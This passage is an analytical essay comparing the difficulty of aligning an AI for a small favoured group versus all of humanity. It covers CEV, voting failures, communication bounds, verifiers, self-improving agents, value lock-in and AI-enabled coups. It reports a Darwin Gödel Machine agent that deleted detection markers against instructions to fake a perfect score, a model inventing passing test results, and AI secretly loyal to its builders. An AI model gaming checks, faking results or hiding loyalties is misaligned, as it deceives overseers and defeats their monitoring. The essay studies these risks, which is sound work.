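Serving a small group simplifies the third step less than one might expect. Yudkowsky did not want the AI to extrapolate who somebody would become alone in a padded cell. An AI for one family must therefore predict how the family's members would change through contact with teachers, colleagues and strangers. It has to understand outsiders even though it gives their wishes no weight.

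Yudkowsky treated the choice of whose wishes to extrapolate as separable from the rest of his proposal. If humanity's extrapolated wishes turned out badly, he thought the programmers might start instead from one idealised human, or from an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. He would allow them about three attempts, because trying until they got a result they liked would be rigging it.

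In the last step, the AI may replace the entire procedure if the people it serves would want that. A proof of its successor's stability therefore has to cover the conditions for replacement as well as the procedure itself. These conditions have the same form whether they refer to the wishes of 100 people or of everyone.

A large population may be easier to extrapolate than one person. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of humanity would agree with some proposal, even if it couldn't reliably predict any individual's answer. Suppose that each person has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of everyone else. For one person, the AI's best guess is wrong one time in five. With about 2,650 people, it can be 99 per cent confident that the share who agree is between 78 and 82 per cent. A favoured group of a few thousand would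 therefore have most of this advantage. Averaging doesn't help with mistakes that affect every prediction in the same way, such as a false theory of how people change when they learn more.

### The case for fewer minds

In 2011 a LessWrong user proposed running CEV on a chosen group, and suggested the winners of Nobel Prizes other than the Peace Prize. The builders might need people's minds as input before they could let the AI do anything. A universal CEV would then require scanning seven billion brains, and some people would refuse. If the first attempt disrupted the whole world and produced nothing useful, there would be little enthusiasm for a second.

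The user also expected similar people to have fewer conflicting goals, which would make it easier for the AI to find a clear answer. A quicker project would leave careless builders less time to finish a dangerous AI first.

One reply was that the builders could choose people by lottery. A random sample of about 4,150 people is enough to estimate, with 99 per cent confidence, the share of humanity that would agree with something to within two percentage points, whatever the true share. This removes nearly all the extra scanning without favouring anybody. But a sample is poor at detecting strong objections from small minorities, which are supposed to count heavily in CEV. There is about an 86 per cent chance that the sample would include nobody from a people of 300,000.

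Another user pointed out that Nobel Prize winners differ from other people mainly in intelligence, and the procedure already works out what everyone would want if they were cleverer. There is no particular reason to think that great scientists have better characters. They might also have similar backgrounds and unusually large egos, so they could all share the same error.

Similar people would probably have fewer conflicts, but Yudkowsky hoped that conflict would matter less than it seems to, even among billions of people. He reasoned that hatreds between hostile peoples tend to cancel out because they point in opposite directions, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. He also thought that many disagreements come from factual mistakes, which the extrapolation would correct. He had no measurements to support this, and he accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent.

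According to the forum proposal, fairness is a minor consideration, because leaving people out of the first calculation matters very little compared with all the happiness and suffering at stake, especially since the chosen group might later decide to include everyone. Yudkowsky gave fairness much more weight. He asked who would judge which people are wisest. If the programmers judge, he argued, they are taking over the world by proxy, and the al-Qaeda programmers in his thought experiment would choose their own wise men just as confidently.

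His test was to delete an adviser's own name from any advice before considering it, which rules out "serve my group". The al-Qaeda programmers could accept the advice to include everyone, even though most of the world is not Muslim, because they expect people who know more and think longer to convert to Islam.

The forum user who made the proposal replied that nobody is behind a veil of ignorance. On this view, someone who judges al-Qaeda to be worse than humanity and Nobel Prize winners to be better can consistently want al-Qaeda to build an AI on everyone's values while building their own on the prize winners' values. Another user answered that programmers are ignorant of some features of their own morality. That seems right, since the terrorists would be just as sure of their judgement. The argument gives builders a reason to include everyone, but it doesn't show that including everyone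 is as easy as including a few.

Agreement on whom to include could also save work. Arbital, like Yudkowsky and Soares, treats everyone now alive as the obvious choice. One commenter there doubted this, because people could just as well argue for counting the dead or future generations, or for giving the rich more weight. A favoured group can have the same argument. If a company builds an AI for its shareholders, the shareholders have to decide whether each person counts equally or each share does.

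### Wishes to harm other people

Hibbard used the term "semantic surgery" for filtering hostile wishes out of the values that builders give the AI. The builders would not alter the people who held those wishes.

Yudkowsky was wary of that approach. If the programmers extrapolate compassion and leave out hatred, they are relying on their own judgement that compassion is better. That judgement came from human minds, so he wanted the AI to find it there and act on it without the programmers' help. He admitted that this might fail. If 80 per cent of humanity turned out to be selfish at heart, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent.

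Arbital proposes a compromise that uses a chosen group to check the result for everyone:

1. The AI extrapolates the wishes of everyone alive.
2. It also extrapolates the wishes of the people who contributed to the project, and uses these only to accept or reject the first result.
3. If it rejects the first result, it extrapolates everyone again, leaving out whatever in each person would disregard others if that person had unchecked power.
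4. The contributors' extrapolated wishes decide whether to accept this second result. If they reject it, the AI shuts down.

This version of the universal project includes the restricted one, because the builders have to extrapolate the contributors' values as well as everyone else's. It therefore takes more work, but most of the extra work repeats the same method. The exception is the filter in the third step. A favoured group that didn't care about outsiders could omit the part of the filter that protects them.

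Thomas Cederborg argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that the usual ways of combining people's wishes are dangerous when a powerful AI carries out the result. Some voting rules always choose an option if it beats each of the others in a one-to-one vote. If 51 per cent of people agree about everything and would slightly prefer the other 49 per cent to suffer, an AI following such a rule would make the 49 per cent suffer. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cares would not risk a civil war over such a policy, but a sufficiently powerful AI removes that risk. In a group of 100, 51 members could produce the same result.

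Another method has each person's delegate bargain with the others, knowing that if they fail to agree, the AI will follow the wishes of one person chosen at random. This helps minorities, but it helps cruel ones most. Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a note of 2023 on Arbital. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If bargaining fails, everyone else can expect

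0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

An empty universe, worth 0, would be better than that, so the majority would give up almost anything to reach an agreement. One cruel member of a group of 100 has as much bargaining power as 80 million cruel people in a population of eight billion. A group that chooses its members carefully might have no cruel members, and its task would then be easier than that of a project for everyone.

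Adding up utility functions can fail in a different way. Cederborg considers an AI that first rescales each person's function to have the same variance across all the options. One person, Bob, gives one option the highest score and every other option the lowest, so his function has very little variance and the rescaling magnifies it. Suppose each of the other people likes half of the options and dislikes the rest. After rescaling, the difference between good and bad options is 2 for each of them and roughly the square root of the number of options for Bob. He can overrule 99 other people once there are about 39,000 options, and eight billion once there are about 2.6 × 10²⁰. An AI choosing between entire futures would have far more options, so Bob could overrule either group, though the smaller one is more vulnerable.

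Cederborg argues that one obvious repair, allowing only actions that make nobody worse off, would leave an AI serving billions of people with no permitted actions, because every option, including doing nothing, makes somebody worse off. An AI serving a few friends who want compatible things might still have some permitted actions.

Cederborg thinks these failures have a common cause. A clever AI can get around most constraints, so the AI's goals for Steve, an ordinary person, matter most to him. If the AI does what a group wants, Steve has no meaningful influence over those goals. Cederborg also thinks extrapolating a group is a different kind of operation from extrapolating a person. A person has wants before anybody extrapolates them, but a group has wants only after somebody has supplied a rule for settling its disagreements, and its members may disagree about the rule.

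*AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) also distinguishes between one person and any group, on the grounds that people are not aligned with each other at any level above the individual. But a single person may have conflicting values too, as Critch suggested and as Yudkowsky's notion of muddle allows.

Steve might prefer each person to have a separate extrapolation, with control over their own life. Yudkowsky rejected this as a starting point because the programmers would have to fix permanent rules for how the separate wishes interact, and no individual's wishes could later change those rules. Separate procedures also could not turn themselves into a collective one, although a collective procedure could decide to give individuals control. A family that gave each member a separate share of the AI would face the same difficulty.

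### The cost of reaching agreement

CEV would have the AI predict what people would conclude. Builders could instead let people and machines exchange judgements until they agree. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) models this process mathematically, and the 2026 version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves a lower limit on how much communication it can require.

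The model contains N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective gives every possible state of affairs a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with their own priors and private information, send each other messages, and revise their estimates of the scores. They have agreed when, for each objective, any two agents' estimates differ by at most a small ε with probability above 1 − δ. The agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and never lie.

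Nayebi shows that, for some objectives and priors, any method of reaching agreement requires at least a fixed multiple of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits of communication. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this figure, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Since the theorem leaves the multiple unspecified, we can use it to compare groups but not to calculate an actual cost. With the same objectives and the same ε, the comparison looks like this:

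| Who has to agree | N | N² | Compared with one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person and an AI | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 people and an AI | 101 | 10,201 | About 2,550 times as much |
| Eight billion people and an AI | 8,000,000,001 | About 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | About 1.6 × 10¹⁹ times as much |

On this measure, an AI for everyone needs about six million billion times as much communication as an AI for 100 people. Nayebi also describes a method that always reaches agreement, so the task is possible in principle, but the upper bound on the number of messages it needs includes a term proportional to N⁷. Going from 100 people to eight billion multiplies that term by about 2 × 10⁵⁵.

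These figures don't settle whether the two projects are equally hard, because N is the number of agents who must agree, which can be very different from the number of people the AI serves. Two programmers could give an AI the goal of serving everyone without consulting anybody else. When Nayebi applies the model to current methods of training AI, the human agents are the raters who judge an AI's answers. Suppose ten raters train one AI to serve the whole world, while all 100 members of a club insist on helping to train another. N is then 11 for the universal AI and 101 for the club's, which makes the lower limit about 84 times as high for the club's AI.

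The large figure applies only if eight billion people must come to agree on every objective. Harsanyi's weighted sum doesn't require this, since the AI can give each person some weight while they still want different things. The theorem also covers the worst case, and people who start with nearly the same estimates may have nothing to discuss.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that builders should look for consensus on a small number of objectives. This advice also applies to small groups, because the number of objectives, M, can be large even for one person. If Fred insisted on a separate objective for each of the hundreds of drives in Yudkowsky's sketch of human psychology, his AI would have a higher M than an AI with only the everyone goal.

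Under further assumptions about how the agents communicate, the lower limit becomes a multiple of

M × N² × (D × ν + log(1/ε))

Here ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are, and D is the number of possible states of affairs for whichever objective has the fewest. If the only objective concerns who is alive, and the agents distinguish every combination of living and dead people, then 100 people have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. For eight billion people, the number of combinations has more than two billion digits. If the objective depends only on how many people survive, D is 101 for the small group and 8,000,000,001 for everyone. Counting survivors among all of humanity involves far fewer states than tracking 100 individuals, so how builders word an objective can matter more than how many people it covers. D matters less the closer the priors are.

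Leaving people out reduces the number of unusual cases an AI must handle. Nayebi argues that agents with limited computing power that can examine only a sample of situations will inevitably miss some rare and disastrous ones, and should concentrate on the situations most important for safety. A medical condition that affects one person in a million probably affects nobody in a group of 100, but it affects about 8,000 people worldwide. An AI for everyone has to handle their cases correctly, while the builders of an AI for the small group may never need to think about them.

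### One verifier for different specifications

Once builders have written down what they want, they can separate it from the part of the system that checks whether the AI will comply. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed such designs in 2024 under the name "guaranteed safe AI". In these designs, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is accurate.

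An engineer could replace the list goal with the everyone goal in the specification without changing the verifier, because a proof checker applies the same rules to every sentence. If the verifier stays outside the AI and checks every plan, a new version of the AI has to pass the same checks as the old one. Nobody has to prove in advance that the new version's reasoning is trustworthy, so the Löbian obstacle returns only if the AI may also replace the verifier.

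Checking the wider specification may take longer, depending on its form. If the verifier needs a separate proof for each person, the everyone goal requires 80 million times as many checks as the list goal, but at a millionth of a second per check, eight billion checks take a little over two hours. One general proof that the AI's plan is safe for any person would cover both goals.

The difference is more serious if the specification limits the total risk. Suppose the chance that the AI causes even one death must be at most 1 per cent, and the proof adds up the risks to individuals. With 100 people, the average risk per person can be as high as 1 in 10,000. With eight billion, it can be only 1 in 800 billion, and proving that would need a far more accurate world model. The builders could instead apply the limit of 1 in 10,000 to each person in both projects, which would make the standards look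 equal, but this would allow an expected 800,000 deaths in the universal project, compared with 0.01 in the restricted one.

The world model may be nearly as large for the list goal. A war or an epidemic that begins among outsiders can kill the people on the list, so the AI has to predict what outsiders will do. The builders could use a much smaller model if the 100 people lived in a sealed bunker with their own food and air and were content to stay there.

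## Self-improvement by testing instead of proof

Builders can accept a rewrite because it does well in tests, instead of requiring a proof that it is safe. The Löbian obstacle then no longer applies, because it limits only what an agent can prove. The remaining claim is that testing whether a successor has kept its values is about as hard for an AI that serves a favoured group as for one that serves everyone. Self-improving programs that rely on tests already exist, but their tests have mostly measured skill rather than values.

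### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with scores on programming tasks. They argue that nobody can prove in practice that a change to an AI system will help. For example, a new tool for testing code sounds useful for a programming agent but may confuse one with a different set-up.

Each agent in their system consists of ordinary code wrapped around a language model. The code determines which tools the model has and how it approaches a task. An agent can rewrite this code but not the model. The system starts with one agent and builds up an archive of its descendants, adding to it in rounds:

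1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the records of its own past tests and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the improvement, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

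After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of faults in real software, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. Progress soon slowed when Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes. They also made less progress when they kept only the latest version, because one bad change made the next improvement harder. With the archive, the system could recover from bad changes, and the best agent's line of descent includes two drops in score. The improvements also worked with a newer language model, raising its score from 19 to 59.5 per cent.

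These scores are no longer remarkable. *When AI builds itself*, a report by the AI company Anthropic, says that by June 2026 AI had come close to the maximum score on SWE-bench. But the experiment showed that a program can improve itself substantially without proving anything.

It also showed that picking the top scorer can overstate how good it is. On a second collection of tasks, Polyglot, the system compared agents on 50 tasks, and the best score rose from 14 to 38 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues tested the first and best agents on the whole collection, the rise was from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, a gain nearly a third smaller. Such a gap is expected when a system picks the highest of many scores on a small test, because some of the winner's success is luck. Builders who chose whichever successor looked most faithful on 50 questions would have the same problem, whether they wanted it to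 be faithful to one family or to humanity.

### A perfect score without the task

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the language model, which sometimes wrote as if it had used a tool when it had not. In one case it wrote out passing results for six software tests without running any of them.

To detect this, the agent's code recorded special markers whenever the model really used a tool. A checking program then searched the model's own text for the same markers, which would show that the model was imitating a tool. Scores were averaged over three tasks, and the maximum was 2. One agent legitimately reached 1.67, after its ancestors had tried remedies such as deleting the invented results.

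Another agent scored a perfect 2 after only two changes in its line of descent. It had removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still pretend, but the checking program could no longer detect it. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking program from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see the program.

A rule that accepted the highest score would have chosen the cheat. The same could happen with either of the example goals. Suppose the builders score each successor by how many of the relevant people are listed as alive in an official register. A successor that can edit the register can get a perfect score while people die, whether the register has 100 names or eight billion. But members of a small group would probably notice sooner, because they know each other. A false entry for someone in a remote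 village might go unnoticed for years.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose builders want to be 95 per cent confident that a successor betrays the people it serves in fewer than 1 in 1,000 decisions. The successor must pass about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, it must pass about 300,000. The builders must repeat all the trials for the next successor.

These numbers don't depend on how many people the AI serves, if the trials are a fair sample of the decisions it will face. A successor with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 decisions still has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the AI rewrites itself often, these small risks could accumulate, as Yudkowsky worried.

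It is also hard to test a successor on a fair sample of the situations it will face. A more capable successor will meet situations that its predecessors never met, partly because it creates them. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests leave out safety, repeated self-improvement could amplify a fault from one generation to the next. An AI that serves everyone may need more varied tests because it has more unusual cases to handle, but an AI that serves a small group may also need them if the group wants to run an empire.

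Testing is harder to rely on in some later systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change its tests or its rule for choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two related systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. If an AI can rewrite the procedure that decides which changes to keep, its builders have to trust that procedure too, much as they would if the AI could replace its own verifier.

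*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two more systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on clades, each made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. Such a measure would suit a test of values, because a faithful agent is little use if its descendants are treacherous, but builders can test only the descendants that already exist. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works on a task, so the version tested beforehand may be replaced before the task is finished. Neither difficulty depends on whether the AI serves everyone or a favoured group.

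### AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic

The leading companies already use AI to develop AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI effort for every working day of human effort. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But somebody had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People still decide what to study and which results to pursue.

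Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that by August Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas Anthropic measured.

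METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data later in the year. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't easily check these figures.

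None of this work comes with a proof that a new model has kept its predecessor's values. OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely while keeping AI aligned, meaning that it still does what people intend. The companies rely on tests, human judgement and monitoring. Raj reports that an automatic monitor at Anthropic checks every action by an AI agent before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked about 1 in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. The company's systems also flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further review, and pass about 50 of them to people.

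A company that served only its owners could use the same monitor with different rules about what to block. It might need fewer rules if the owners didn't mind what happened to outsiders. But the monitor would still have to recognise an agent working against the owners, which is the harder task.

### Keeping values for millions of years

Testing and copying might be enough to preserve values for far longer than any company has existed. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that if AI could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, an institution run by such AI could pursue almost any values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The argument doesn't require any proof about successors.

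They begin with storage. Digital error correction stores information with enough repetition that a computer can find and repair damage. An institution can also keep copies in different places. Suppose it keeps one copy at each of ten sites, each site has an independent 1 per cent chance of burning down in any year, and the institution replaces lost copies every January. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁴ over a million years.

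The institution must also remain motivated to act on the stored values. If an AI has no explicit utility function and its values are spread across many habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be, new experiences might change those values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could refer difficult decisions to a fresh copy of the original AI, whose values have had no chance to drift. It could brief several copies in different ways and have them discuss the answer.

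The institution could counter random drift by taking a majority vote among several AIs. If each of 11 AIs independently has a 10 per cent chance of judging wrongly, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 votes.

Finally, the institution has to survive. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. It could then spread its copies across the planet and watch for anyone building a rival.

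Most of this doesn't depend on what the values are. Finnveden and colleagues' examples include making a civilisation's decisions democratically and always doing what "some particular group of humans" would have wanted. Error correction works on the digits in a file, whatever they mean. Even a register of eight billion people, with 1,000 bytes for each, would fit on one eight-terabyte hard drive. Resetting an AI restores whatever values it started with. Finnveden and colleagues also want some institutions to stay open to change through voting or moral reflection, and think protecting this openness might require some of the same methods as locking in narrower values.

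The content of the values matters more when the institution thinks about philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues allow that all institutions that pursue moral questions far enough might end up behaving similarly, perhaps because there are moral facts to discover. If those facts support equal concern for everyone, an AI that serves one family could keep its values only by refusing to think about certain questions, while an AI that serves everyone could keep its values without avoiding them. But nobody knows whether moral inquiry would lead to equal concern, or even whether it would lead every institution to the same conclusion.

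Whom the institution serves also matters when it is seeking power. The world's governments are more likely to agree to an institution that serves all their citizens than to one that serves only the royal family of Norway. A group that already controlled most of the world's AI might not need the governments' agreement.

The argument is weakest when the institution wants its AI to keep improving. Copying and resetting keep a system as it is, and error correction can only detect whether a file has changed. If the AI deliberately redesigns itself, comparing the new version with the old one will show thousands of differences but not which of them affect its values. The original AI could supervise the new one, but it might not understand the plans it had to judge. Voting among 11 copies doesn't help if they all share the same misunderstanding. Anthropic raises a similar worry that rare faults in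 its own models might compound as the models build their successors.

Finnveden and colleagues offer a partial answer. Supervisors that can't assess every action may still be able to prevent catastrophic ones, and a cautious institution can keep its AI away from situations that might change its values. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift from within, though they can't rule out every source of it. But they are most confident about a civilisation that is willing to stop progressing, and they reason mainly about AI of roughly human ability. So they make a good case that an institution could preserve the values of an AI it has stopped improving, but a weaker one for an AI that keeps becoming more capable, whether it serves 100 people or everyone.

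### Asking the people an AI serves

A favoured group seems to have an advantage in testing because its members can say whether the AI is doing what they want. In an afternoon, 100 members could each judge 30 of a successor's decisions, giving 3,000 verdicts. An AI that serves everyone can't consult eight billion people every time it changes its code, and many of them would disagree with one another.

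However, the builders of an AI for everyone could again choose a panel of 100 people by lottery and ask them. The panel might misjudge what other people want, while the members of a favoured group speak for themselves, so the group keeps some advantage, especially if its members agree with each other.

People can also only judge what they understand. Ann can tell whether her AI booked the right train, but perhaps not whether its plan for her savings will ruin her in 20 years. If builders select successors by how much approval they win, they may get one that is good at winning approval, as Zhang and colleagues got an agent that was good at avoiding detection.

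Loyalty matters most in situations that rarely arise. An AI might obey a ruler for ten years without anyone learning what it would do if he fell ill or quarrelled with his heirs. Asking him whether he is satisfied today wouldn't tell them. Builders could put the AI through simulated crises or study its internal workings, but they would need the same methods to find out whether an AI that serves everyone would remain fair under pressure.

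A small group that did obtain loyal systems could be very dangerous. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how a few people, or even one, might use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. Coup leaders normally need soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help. If AI systems loyal only to the leaders replaced these people, that check would disappear. The report also considers AI systems secretly loyal to the heads of an AI project, and officials who gain sole access to AI with superhuman abilities in fields such as strategy and persuasion.

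Secret loyalty makes testing harder for both kinds of project. An inspector can't clear an AI that supposedly serves everyone just because it usually helps people, since it may favour somebody when the stakes are high. A dictator has the same problem, because the engineers who built his AI might have made it loyal to themselves, and its obedience so far wouldn't rule that out. Although he can judge whether the AI satisfies him, he can't ask everyone else in the world whether it secretly works for them.

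Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share their most advanced systems with several stakeholders. They also want governments to buy AI for critical purposes from several independent providers. These measures limit the damage if one test fails. They suit a project that serves everyone better than a would-be dictator, who would have to share power with some of the people he wants to exclude.

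If such a group took power, it might rule for much longer than past dictators did. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that leaders' deaths were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which suggests that dictators would stay in power only about four years longer on average if they did not age, so most presumably fall for other reasons. Loyal AI could remove several of the reasons dictators fall, because it need not die and could replace the human supporters who might rebel. If the methods in *AGI and Lock-in* work, they could preserve that group's rule as effectively as they could preserve a democracy.
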